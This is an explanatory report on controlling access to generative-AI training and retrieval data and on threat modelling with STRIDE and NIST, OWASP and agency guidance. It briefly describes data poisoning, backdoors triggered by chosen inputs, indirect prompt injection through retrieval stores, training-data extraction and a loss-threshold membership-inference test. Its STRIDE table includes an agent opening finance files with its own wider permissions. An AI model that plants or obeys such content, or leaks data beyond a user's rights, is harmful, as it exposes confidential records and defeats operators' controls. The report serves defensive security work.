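# Access control for machine-learning datasets and threat modelling for generative AI

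## The data behind a generative system, and what a threat model is

Access control for machine-learning datasets means deciding who may read and who may change the data behind a machine-learning system, and enforcing those decisions. Threat modelling means working out how a system could fail, or how somebody could make it fail, and what to do about it. Both practices are older than generative AI, the branch of AI whose models produce text, images or other content that resembles their training data. Generative AI complicates both because a model can reveal what it learned from a document to people who have no right to open that document, and a person who can alter the documents can alter the model's behaviour.

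Read access is permission to see or copy data, which loses its confidentiality when controls on that access fail. Write access is the ability to add, change or delete data, and a failure to control it compromises the data's integrity. People can have write access that nobody granted them. For example, the owner of a website has write access to any training set that a developer compiles by copying that site.

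### From collection to output

A dataset here is any stored collection that shapes how a system behaves. The largest is usually the pretraining data. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind most text assistants, is a network of numerical weights. Pretraining adjusts those weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. To collect that much text, developers run scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, so everyone who publishes on those pages in effect writes to the dataset. The developer's engineers and training programs can read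 it, and so can anyone else if the developer releases it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, this dataset consists of ideal answers that people wrote for the purpose. Staff and contractors write such data, and the training team reads it. A company that adapts a model to its own work may use its internal documents instead. Every employee who ever edited one of those documents has then written to the fine-tuning data, mostly without knowing it.

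Preference data records which of several answers people liked best. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Labelling contractors often make the comparisons. Developers may deliberately spread this work over many people, which gives each person a small influence on the scores.

Evaluation data consists of test questions and expected answers, written by test staff, that a developer uses to judge whether a model is fit for release. Ideally, training never uses this data, because a model that has already seen the test will score well because of that exposure rather than its ability. Write access also matters, because a faulty model can pass a test that someone has altered.

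A model can use a retrieval store without training on it. When a user asks a question, a search program looks through the stored documents, picks those that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Anyone who can edit a stored document can change later answers without retraining the model. Because the search program reads the store on the user's behalf, the user also has indirect read access to it.

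User logs hold the prompts, the answers and any ratings. Users add to them by using the system, and operators read them to find faults and abuse. A developer may also turn logs into new fine-tuning data, which feeds data from use back into training. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) warn in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, another NIST publication, that a model, its weights and the data it handles can form closed loops vulnerable to manipulation.

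A program may also read from or write to any of these stores. An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs, for instance by running code or opening a web page. An agent that summarises a meeting and saves the summary in a shared folder has written to the retrieval store with whatever permissions somebody gave it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of security practitioners, gives the relevant question: "What can the model read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges?"

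Several organisations usually share this chain, and OWASP divides responsibility according to how a company obtains its model. A customer of a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data, user identities and tool permissions. A company that runs somebody else's model on its own machines is also responsible for the integrity of the model files and the security of the servers. A company that trains or adapts a model takes on the training data, the evaluation process and the decision to release. Real products mix these arrangements, so OWASP advises recording who is responsible for each component.

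### A company assistant and its permissions

In this example, a company has built an assistant for its staff by fine-tuning a model on its internal documents. The assistant can also retrieve those documents when somebody asks a question. The documents fall into four sets, and the five employees who use the assistant have the following read permissions.

| User | Handbook | Sales | Finance | Personnel |
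|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no | yes |
| Dev | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Eve | yes | no | no | no |

Everybody may read the handbook, and nobody may read all four sets.

The simplest way to hold such permissions is an access control list, a record attached to a document or store that shows which users or groups may do what with it. The list on the finance set names Ben and Dev. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the lists in common file systems such as SharePoint and Google Workspace, where an entry can be a person or a group. One entry for a mailing list can therefore give hundreds of people read access, and who has that access changes whenever the list's membership does.

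Role-based control attaches permissions to jobs. Ben can read the finance set because he is a finance analyst, and he loses access the day he moves to another department. Attribute-based control decides each request by applying a rule to facts about the user, the document and the circumstances. For example, Dev may open an unpublished quarterly report only from the company's home country and only until the quarter closes. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, applies both ideas to retrieval. It lists identity, role, data classification, geography, contractual permissions, expiry dates and business purpose among the relevant facts, and proposes that the system log the reason for every decision to allow, deny or redact.

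Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. For example, a program that compiles the weekly sales summary can read the sales set and write only to the folder where the summary goes, and it has no access to finance or personnel data. The rule is easy to break with an assistant because its builders do not know in advance what people will ask, so it is convenient to let the search program read everything.

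### What training does to permissions

An access control list applies to a document. During training, each document slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the next document changes many of the same weights again. No part of the resulting model corresponds to the finance set, so the finance set's list cannot be applied to any part of it. If the company fine-tunes a model on all four sets and gives it to all five users, Eve can query it even though it has learned from personnel files she is not allowed to open.

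Bhatt and colleagues describe almost this case. A company fine-tunes a model on data that includes its pay policies, and an employee outside the personnel department then learns those policies by using the model. They argue that such training "flattens internal data silos". A paraphrase is enough to reveal a confidential policy, and one could appear without any attack, for example while the assistant drafts a routine email. The scenario is hypothetical, and its authors work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product built on the remedy they propose. But Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, also conclude that a company's access controls can "completely break down" when a model fine-tuned on separated data serves people with different rights.

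*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restoring the separation by assigning each permission level its own portion of the network is impractical, because what a model learned from restricted documents is nearly impossible to divide cleanly from its general abilities without making the model worse. This claim deserves some caution because the paper proposes a competing method, which works on the model's internal activity while it answers.

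Provenance records, which show where data came from and who changed it, when and how, are also hard to keep complete. Booth and colleagues point out that ordinary version control works well for the code that defines a model, but that developers struggle to track everything that went into the final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning. They recommend that an organisation document the parts it cannot track.

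Retrieval leaves each document whole and its list intact, so a program can check the list before it passes any text to the model. According to *AGL-1*, many company systems start out without this check and search only for the most similar documents. In the example, such a system would put a finance forecast into the answer to Eve's question about next year's budget. It is risky to let the model decide what the user may see once the text is in its input. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) counts the user's prompt, outside documents and available tools as input, and observes that models often use all of it without recognising which parts the user has a right to.

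### What a threat model is

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Threat modellers usually organise the work around four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains one at a time in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

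The first question is "What are we working on?" People often replace "working on" with "building", but Shostack advises against this because it can lead the team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. This month, the company's team might only be adding the personnel set to the retrieval store. The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that people who don't know security jargon can answer it. Chloe, who handles personnel files every day, may see a danger that the engineers miss.

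The team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to somebody else. Removing a risk sometimes means dropping a feature. For example, the team might decide that nobody needs an assistant that knows about disciplinary cases and leave those files out. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the analysis found real problems, whether anyone fixed them and whether the effort was worth the time. The Manifesto's wording is "a good enough job". Shostack agrees that this suits beginners, but he thinks it draws attention away from improvement over the years.

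To answer the first question, teams often draw a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists its four basic elements: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. For the company assistant, the five employees are external entities. The search program, the fine-tuning job and the model are processes, and the four document sets, the weights and the logs are data stores. The team then adds trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parties or components that the team trusts to different degrees. One runs between the employees and the assistant. Another would surround any document that came from outside the company, such as a customer's letter in the sales set.

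The diagram also shows an indirect path from the personnel set to Eve, which a list of file permissions would not show. Arrows run from the personnel set through the fine-tuning job to the weights, and from the model to Eve, but no arrow runs directly from the personnel set to Eve.

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six types of threat.

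| Type | Meaning | A case in the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | Eve signs in as Ben and asks about finance |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a sales document before the next fine-tuning run |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | The editor denies the change, and the store keeps no history |
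| Information disclosure | Data reaching someone with no right to it | The assistant tells Ana what a personnel file contains |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A retrieved document sets the assistant a task so long that nobody gets an answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | Eve gets an agent to open finance files with its own wider permissions |

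An analyst goes through the diagram element by element, using STRIDE to decide which types of threat to consider at each. For a data store, for instance, the analyst considers information disclosure. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the method as fairly easy to use, but they also cite an earlier evaluation by Scandariato and others, who found that it is time-consuming and that analysts using it tend to overlook threats. Drawing the system in enough detail takes effort and expert knowledge. Several researchers have adapted STRIDE for AI.

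### The main threats, and what kind of failure each one is

Vassilev and colleagues give the most widely applicable vocabulary for attacks on generative systems. They sort attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service, control what it produces, obtain restricted information, or get around the owner's limits on its use. They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls, which may be training data, the model itself, documents the model will read at run time, or only the ability to send it questions. An attacker who controls training data or run-time documents has write access to them.

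Poisoning is a failure to control who can write to the data. In the NIST glossary, data poisoning means that an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. One variety plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, so ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Many researchers also speak of poisoning a retrieval store. NIST classifies that as indirect prompt injection, where hidden instructions or misleading text in outside material steer the model against the wishes of its operator or user. Such instructions can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell a document's contents from a command. In both cases the remedy begins with controlling who can write to the data, so the wider sense of poisoning is more useful for access control.

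Extraction is a read failure, because someone obtains data they are not authorised to read. The glossary uses "training data extraction" only for recovering a generative model's training data by prompting it with specific inputs. This is possible because the model memorises some training text, storing it in the weights closely enough to reproduce it. An attacker can also extract restricted text from a retrieval store through the model's answers, with the same loss of confidentiality.

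Membership inference is a narrower read failure. The attacker already has a record, or a good guess at one, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error, or loss, on the examples it trains on. The method of Yeom and others, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as among the most efficient, uses this difference. The attacker declares a record x a member if L(x) < τ, where L(x) is the loss on x and τ is the average loss on training examples. Even a yes or no can do harm. If Ana can confirm that a warning letter to a named colleague was in the fine-tuning data, she has learned that the letter exists.

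A single attack can compromise both integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under both, since an attacker with write access can plant behaviour that later leaks data.

Unwanted output, the loosest of these terms, is anything the system produces that its operator or users would not want, such as a confidential salary, an insult, dangerous instructions or a false statement of company policy. The NIST taxonomy doesn't include the term. Its nearest terms are "misaligned outputs", which it classes as a violation of integrity, and "misuse enablement", where a user deliberately gets around a system's restrictions. Both assume an adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures that occur without one, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

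Unwanted output often occurs without an attacker. The assistant may misstate the holiday allowance because the handbook is out of date, or mention Chloe's personnel notes in an email that Ana innocently asked it to draft. The second case is also a read failure and has the same effect as extraction. A team that used only the NIST list to answer "What can go wrong?" would miss both cases, and the Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

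Several kinds of evidence bear on how to prevent these failures. Official guidance from agencies and standards bodies is a fair sign of expert agreement but a weak sign that a measure works. A formal analysis can prove that a rule prevents a leak, as long as its assumptions hold in the system at hand. Experiments show how an attack or defence affected particular models under conditions the researchers chose. Measurements of public datasets show how exposed real training data is, though private collections may be more or less exposed. Incident reports show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Case studies of threat modelling describe what a team found with a given method, usually on one system and without a full list of the threats the team should have found.

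## Official guidance: who should read and write training data

Security agencies largely agree on how to control access to AI systems' data, and most of what they recommend is established information security applied to new kinds of file. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) wrote the most practical account, a joint information sheet, with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of the UK and New Zealand. Booth and colleagues present NIST's recommendations for developers. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its online AI Exchange guide, focuses on the engineers' working environment.

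### Controlling who can read

An organisation first classifies its data by sensitivity so that it can decide how well to protect each file. The company with the staff assistant might put the handbook in its lowest class and the personnel set in its highest. Booth and colleagues suggest extending the organisation's existing classification policy, which avoids running two schemes that may conflict.

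In ordinary software development, engineers test with invented records and the real ones stay in the live system. Model training needs real data, as OWASP points out, so sensitive records end up in a development environment that the company may have secured as if it held nothing confidential. OWASP recommends separate areas, each with its own access rules, for data from outside suppliers, data engineering, training, application development and data that the live system collects. An application engineer, for example, may need to read training data but have no reason to change it. A separate training area also gives the company a place to test incoming data for poisoning that happened at the supplier or during preparation.

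Within each area, people and programs get only the access their work requires. NIST (2026) applies this to programs in a draft outline of security controls. Organisations should consider giving every training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, and each account should reach only specific datasets. If the company's weekly sales job has its own account, somebody who steals that account's password can't open the personnel set. Separate accounts also make the logs more useful, because each entry points to one program.

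Encryption protects data in storage, in transit and during processing. It prevents someone who copies a disk from reading the files, but it doesn't stop an employee whose account can decrypt them, so the organisation also needs logs. OWASP suggests monitoring these logs for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend securely deleting the data on a drive at the end of its use, for instance by overwriting the data or destroying the encryption key, though neither method removes what a model has already learned from it.

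The agencies also advise that, in general, the output of an AI system "should be classified at the same level as the input data". Under this rule, if the company fine-tunes its assistant on the handbook and the sales set, Ana, Ben and Dev can use it. Adding the finance set excludes Ana. Adding the personnel set as well excludes everyone, because no employee may read all four sets.

The agencies don't specify whether "input data" means the training data or only the text that the model receives with a question. The second reading works for retrieval, where an answer can take on the restrictions of the documents behind it. For a fine-tuned model, only the first reading is safe, but it makes an answer about holiday allowance as restricted as any disciplinary file in the training data. The agencies still prefer that outputs inherit the input data's classification rather than have a separate set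 of guardrails, and a formal proof supports the first reading.

### Controlling who can write

The controls on writing depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular piece of data. The joint sheet by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners yields this sequence:

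1. Before storing a dataset, check it for malicious or inaccurate material and leave out anything suspicious.
2. Compute hashes of the data and sign the version that arrived.
3. When somebody changes the data, have that person sign the new version. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, can confirm whose key it is.
4. Record every change in a ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones. Even a cropped image goes in as a new entry if the developer means to keep it.
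5. Check the database's certificate at the start of each training run.
6. If the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

The ledger is meant to prevent any single party from changing the data undetected. In one common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old record breaks the link to everything after it. An administrator who controls the entire ledger could still recompute all the later hashes, so somebody else should hold a copy of the latest one.

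An append-only record conflicts with the duty to delete. The agencies acknowledge that an organisation may need to remove old material, and recommend the append-only design "where feasible". The company could delete a former employee's file and keep the ledger entry showing that the file existed and who removed it, although that entry may itself be sensitive.

Signatures don't stop an authorised person from making a bad change, and OWASP lists insiders among those who might poison the data. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change to the preference data and instructions that shape an agent's behaviour. It also applies the controls for training data to retrieval stores, since both determine what the model does. In the company, an edit to a sales document would need the same protection whether the assistant is trained on the document or only retrieves it.

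### What a signed list of hashes detects

Suppose that Ana maintains the sales set, which contains a price list, a contract template and a letter from a customer. Call these files f₁, f₂ and f₃. A hash function H turns each file into a value of fixed length, often 256 bits. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same value, so a matching hash is good evidence that a file hasn't changed. Ana makes the list

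M = {(name₁, H(f₁)), (name₂, H(f₂)), (name₃, H(f₃))}

and uses her private key to compute a signature, s = Sign(private key, M). Anyone with her public key can verify that s belongs to M, but producing a valid signature takes the private key. Before fine-tuning, a program verifies the signature, recomputes the three hashes and compares them with the list. It also rejects any file that the list doesn't include.

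| What happened | Signature on the list | File hashes | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | Valid | Match | Goes ahead |
| Somebody altered the price list after Ana signed | Valid | One differs | Stops |
| Somebody altered the price list and put its new hash in Ana's list | Invalid | Match | Stops |
| The customer's letter already contained poisoned text when Ana signed | Valid | Match | Goes ahead |
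| Somebody restored last year's files with last year's signed list | Valid | Match | Goes ahead, unless the program checks the ledger for a newer version |

The poisoned letter passes because Ana computed its hash from the poisoned version. Her signature shows that the letter has not changed since she signed it, but not whether its contents were ever sound. Only the inspection on arrival could have caught the problem. The records still help afterwards, because the company can use them to find out who admitted the letter and which models were trained on it. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing training data after the fact can help identify the root cause of a vulnerability.

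Many public datasets contain web addresses instead of images or pages, so the data can change after publication. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite one case in which this could cost as little as $60. They recommend that whoever compiles the dataset publish a hash for each item and that anyone downloading it discard items that don't match. This check also discards items with harmless changes, such as an image that the site's owner has recompressed.

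Hashes help less with a general web crawl, because nobody has reviewed an original version to compare against. The agencies suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some way of establishing trust exists. Few small developers could follow this advice and still pretrain their own language model, so in practice it pushes them towards using someone else's. For such models, the agencies recommend asking the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material.

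Such a certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's knowledge. OWASP warns that provenance records can be false or incomplete, and that it may be difficult to trace everything when several companies have supplied data, labels and models. It recommends an AI bill of materials, which is a structured inventory of a system's models, datasets and other components. But it adds that the inventory "blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that uses it.

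### NIST's tasks for model developers

The NIST profile by Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A, supplements the agency's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a general set of practices for writing secure software. It gives each task a priority and attaches items marked R, which an organisation should do, or C, which it should consider. These are the main items on access to data and threat modelling:

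| Item | What the developer should do | Task priority |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.2 | Protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and modification | High |
| PS.3.2.R2 | Keep track of models trained on sensitive data, and decide whether only people with existing access to that data should use them | Medium |
| PW.1.1.R1 | Add the relevant AI-specific threats to risk modelling | High |
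| PW.3.1 | Look for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using data, and reduce the risks found | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of data where it is known, and document where it is not | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Put adversarial samples into training and testing data to improve the prevention of attacks | Medium |

"Aligning data" includes preference data. Under PS.1.2, Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of all this data, and the confidentiality of any that isn't public. They list keeping a secure copy for future reference only as something to consider, although a developer without one would struggle to investigate a poisoned model. Under PS.1.3, they recommend storing the model's weights separately from the data, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

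PS.3.2.R2 is similar to the agencies' rule on outputs but weaker. A developer only has to determine whether to limit the model to people cleared for its data, so one who considers the limit and decides against it has still followed the recommendation. It is also oddly placed, in a medium-priority task about keeping provenance data for software releases, where someone designing user permissions might never look.

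PW.1.1.R1 gives seven examples of threats to include in a risk model:

- poisoned training data
- harmful code, or other material that shouldn't be there, in what the model receives or produces
- prompts designed to make the system unusable
- attacks on the supply chain
- unauthorised disclosure of information
- theft of model weights
- misconfigured data pipelines

This list is wider in one respect than the NIST taxonomy of attacks because it includes misconfigured pipelines, which don't require an attacker. Eve receiving the personnel policy through a fine-tuned model would count as unauthorised disclosure, but the team has to make that connection itself. Booth and colleagues also suggest updating the risk model for later versions of the AI model and recommend retesting after any retraining or after adding a data source.

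PW.3, a new practice that isn't in the general framework, covers examining the data itself, which the signed list can't replace. Suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, with human review as an option. Booth and colleagues don't estimate how much poisoned data any of these would find. They accept that some data has no known origin and recommend documenting this, so that an investigator at least knows where to look first.

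The profile covers developing models and integrating them into other software. It excludes deploying and operating AI systems, and it excludes data governance apart from the security of development data. It therefore largely doesn't cover how the assistant checks Eve's permissions when she asks about next year's budget, or whether the company should have collected the personnel data at all. Booth and colleagues describe the profile as a starting point to adapt according to risk, "not a checklist to follow".

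The July 2024 version of the AI profile still appears to be current. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated in April 2026, lists it as final and mentions no revision. However, NIST is revising the general framework. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* as a draft for comment that December. According to a presentation on the update, NIST planned to finish by the end of March 2026 and to add practices on continuous improvement and reliable software updates. The April page still listed version 1.1, which the AI profile extends, as final.

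### Expert agreement and measured effect

Booth and colleagues drew on earlier NIST publications, public comments and a January 2024 workshop with speakers from industry and government. This process would probably expose advice that nobody could follow, but it doesn't measure whether organisations that follow the remaining advice have fewer poisoned models or leaks.

The documents that agree are also not fully independent of one another. CISA helped write the joint sheet, and one of its staff co-wrote the NIST profile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite NIST and OWASP, and NIST's profile refers readers to OWASP's list of vulnerabilities and to NIST's own taxonomy. A recommendation that appears in all of them may have spread from one to another.

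The figures in the joint sheet, both from research published in 2023, cover the cost of buying control over part of a public dataset and the share of Wikipedia an attacker could alter before a snapshot. The agencies give no figure for how much any of their ten practices reduces the risk.

This matters more for some controls than for others. Hashes and signatures rest on well-understood mathematics, and the remaining doubts are practical, such as stolen keys and programs that skip the check. Detecting poisoned data is an empirical problem, and the agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering training data at web scale. They call the work "a best-effort endeavor" and note that subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model.

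The official guidance on telling poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in the data a system meets in use, needs particular caution. It suggests that a slow decline in performance probably means drift and an abrupt one probably means an attack. But an attacker who knows this can make changes slowly, and a backdoor may cause no visible decline until its trigger appears. Steady performance is therefore poor evidence that the data is clean, though the rule may help an operator decide what to investigate first.

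### Duties in law and in standards

The joint sheet and the NIST profile are generally voluntary, though a contract can make either binding. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect and prepare data, examine it for bias and gaps, and use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires security measures, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on confidentiality and attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components.

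Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or access control lists, so a provider has to work out which controls would satisfy the articles. These duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply in late 2026. They probably wouldn't cover the company's assistant while it answers questions about the handbook, but they would if the company used it to screen applicants.

The UK government's AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, is voluntary and more specific. It includes least privilege, threat modelling, separate development environments and records of where public training data came from. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a published European Standard, EN 304 223. A company can choose to follow the standard, or a customer can require it in a contract, but publication alone creates no legal duty.

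NIST is developing control overlays, which are closer to an implementation manual. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the agency renamed the project on October 20, 2026, because an executive order requires US departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The earlier documents have not been changed.

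The project appears to be behind schedule, judging by its public page. In its January outline, NIST aimed to issue a full draft of the overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes such as machine failures or a candidate's success, by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. In October the page still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. The volume on generative AI comes after the predictive one, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The outline's treatment of least privilege is therefore a useful guide to NIST's thinking, but it is a draft written for predictive AI, not generative AI.

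A second NIST project applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, covers the security of AI systems and their data, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. The *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on that draft. The project's page, under its new name *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" in late 2026. For now, a company that wants finished NIST guidance specific to generative AI development must rely mainly on the 2024 profile, despite its gap around deployment.

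### Restricting hazardous biological data

Classification usually protects the owner of the data or the people it describes. Some biosecurity researchers propose grading biological data by risk to protect the public, because some of it might help a model design a more dangerous pathogen. Most biological data would stay open, but only vetted researchers using secure computers could read or train models on the most hazardous data, such as measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads.

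Some developers already restrict data more crudely, by leaving it out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained its genome model Evo 2. This was voluntary and doesn't bind others who can download the same genomes.

The case for keeping biological data open is strong. Laboratories use shared pathogen genomes to track outbreaks, design tests and develop vaccines, and weeks of vetting could do real harm during an epidemic. Vetting may also favour wealthy institutions over researchers in the countries that supplied the samples. Much of the relevant data is already public, and nobody can recall the copies, so someone with an openly available model may be able to fine-tune it on data its developer left out.

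Supporters of restrictions can reply that the most hazardous measurements are scarce and expensive to produce, so controlling new ones could still matter. Whether it does depends largely on how much a model would gain from the restricted data beyond what it can learn from public sources. Tiered access makes most sense for a narrow class of new results, if a laboratory classifies them before publication. An access control list can do very little about genomes that have been on public servers for years.

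## Formal analysis: what permissions mean after training

Because training mixes documents together, a permission has to cover the whole fine-tuned model. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company may give a user a model fine-tuned on sensitive documents only if that user may read every one of those documents. Under this all-documents rule, Eve is excluded if the training data includes a single personnel file she may not read, even among thousands of handbook pages. NIST's profile for developers only recommends that they decide whether they want such a limit.

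To see why the rule prevents leaks, suppose that Dev may read every document used for fine-tuning and that the company started from a public model. Dev could in principle have gathered the same documents and run the same training himself, so he can extract nothing from the model that he couldn't have got from material already open to him. This holds however much the model memorises and however good attacks become. But if the company started from a model it had already tuned on personnel files, Dev must be allowed to read those files as well.

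Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, express the same requirement as non-interference, an older idea from computer security. Let D be the company's documents and D_U the ones that every user in a group U may read. Let f be the whole process of training a model and answering a question x. The system satisfies non-interference if, for any second collection D′ with D_U = D′_U and any set of outputs S,

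Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

If U is Ana alone, rewriting or deleting every finance and personnel file would leave the probability of each possible answer to her question unchanged. She therefore can't learn what the files contain or whether they exist, which also rules out membership inference. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition and also requires that restricted data have no effect on when the model stops generating text.

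Wutschitz and colleagues allow the attacker full access to the model's weights but assume that everyone signs in under their own identity, so their proof doesn't apply if an attacker signs in as another user.

### Pairing documents with users

Bhatt and colleagues represent the permissions as a bipartite graph, with documents on one side, users or groups on the other, and links only between the two sides. A link means that the user may read the document. A biclique is a set of documents and users in which every document is linked to every user. Any biclique is a safe pairing, because the company can train a model on its documents and give the model to its users without breaking the rule.

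The company with the staff assistant has four pairings that can't take in another document set or user:

| Training documents | Users | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve | 5 |
| Handbook, sales | Ana, Ben, Dev | 6 |
| Handbook, sales, finance | Ben, Dev | 6 |
| Handbook, personnel | Chloe | 2 |

The more groups a model serves, the fewer documents it can be trained on, because it can use only those that every group may read. Ana may read the handbook and sales, and Chloe the handbook and personnel, so a model for both can use only the handbook. That model would serve the whole company but contain no information about its customers or budgets. *DOMBA* (2024), which proposes another way to enforce permissions, makes the related objection that emails from a single department may not be enough to train a model to write good emails for the organisation.

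The company could also train all four models and give each employee the one trained on everything that employee may read. This works because the company has only four sets and five users. Tiwari and colleagues calculate that m separately controlled collections could require up to 2^m models, or more than a million for 20 collections. Most of these combinations would match nobody's permissions, but a large company could still need hundreds of models. Permission-aware models are intended to avoid training a separate model for each combination by keeping what they learn from each collection in separate parts.

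### Choosing the largest pairing

If an administrator names the users, a program can choose the documents by checking each access control list only once and keeping the documents that all of those users may read. If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest the pairing with the most links, which balances the number of documents against the number of users.

Finding that pairing is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty is the number of possible groups. Five users form 31 groups, but 40 users form more than a trillion. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

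1. Take each distinct access control list as a starting group of users.
2. Find every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard pairings with too few users or documents, and choose the one with the most links.

In the example, the four lists lead to the four pairings in the table. But the shortcut can miss the largest pairing. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a project plan, and Ana, Ben and Dev may read its budget. Starting from either list gives one document and three users, which makes three links. Pairing both documents with Ana and Ben gives four links, but the shortcut misses this pairing because no document has a list with just those two names. Bhatt and colleagues guarantee that the shortcut finds the largest pairing only if the users in that pairing match an existing list. They consider this likely in a company where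 a few groups control access to most files.

The number of links is also a crude measure of a model's usefulness. The sales and finance pairings tie at six links when each set counts as one document. But if the handbook has 10 files, sales 400 and finance 300, the sales pairing has 1,230 links and the finance pairing 1,420, so the finance pairing ranks higher. The calculation does not account for whether two analysts need a model more than three salespeople do. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important users and documents more weight, but leave this to future work.

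### Mistakes in the lists

All these results assume that the access control lists are correct. The search for the largest pairing favours documents with many readers, so it also favours documents that have been shared too widely by mistake. Suppose someone accidentally shares the personnel set with the whole company. The handbook and personnel sets would then form a pairing with all five users and ten links, more than any other. The program would recommend training on the disciplinary files and giving everyone the model, and this recommendation would meet the proof's conditions.

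Copying causes a similar problem without any mistake in the settings. If Ben pastes next year's budget into a sales document whose list names Ana, the rule permits her to know the budget. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong and that companies must find and correct the errors. Microsoft's *FineACL*, the project behind their work, also studies how attackers could extract data from models when administrators set the lists incorrectly. Until a company has checked its lists, it has proof only that the model respects the recorded permissions, which may differ from the intended ones.

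### Revoking a permission after training

Suppose Ben leaves the finance department after the company has trained a model on the handbook, sales and finance sets. The company can revoke his access to that model and give him the one trained on the handbook and sales sets. Dev's access doesn't change, and nobody has to retrain anything. However, the company needs a record of which documents went into each model. Otherwise the administrator who removes Ben from the finance list won't know to revoke his access to the model too.

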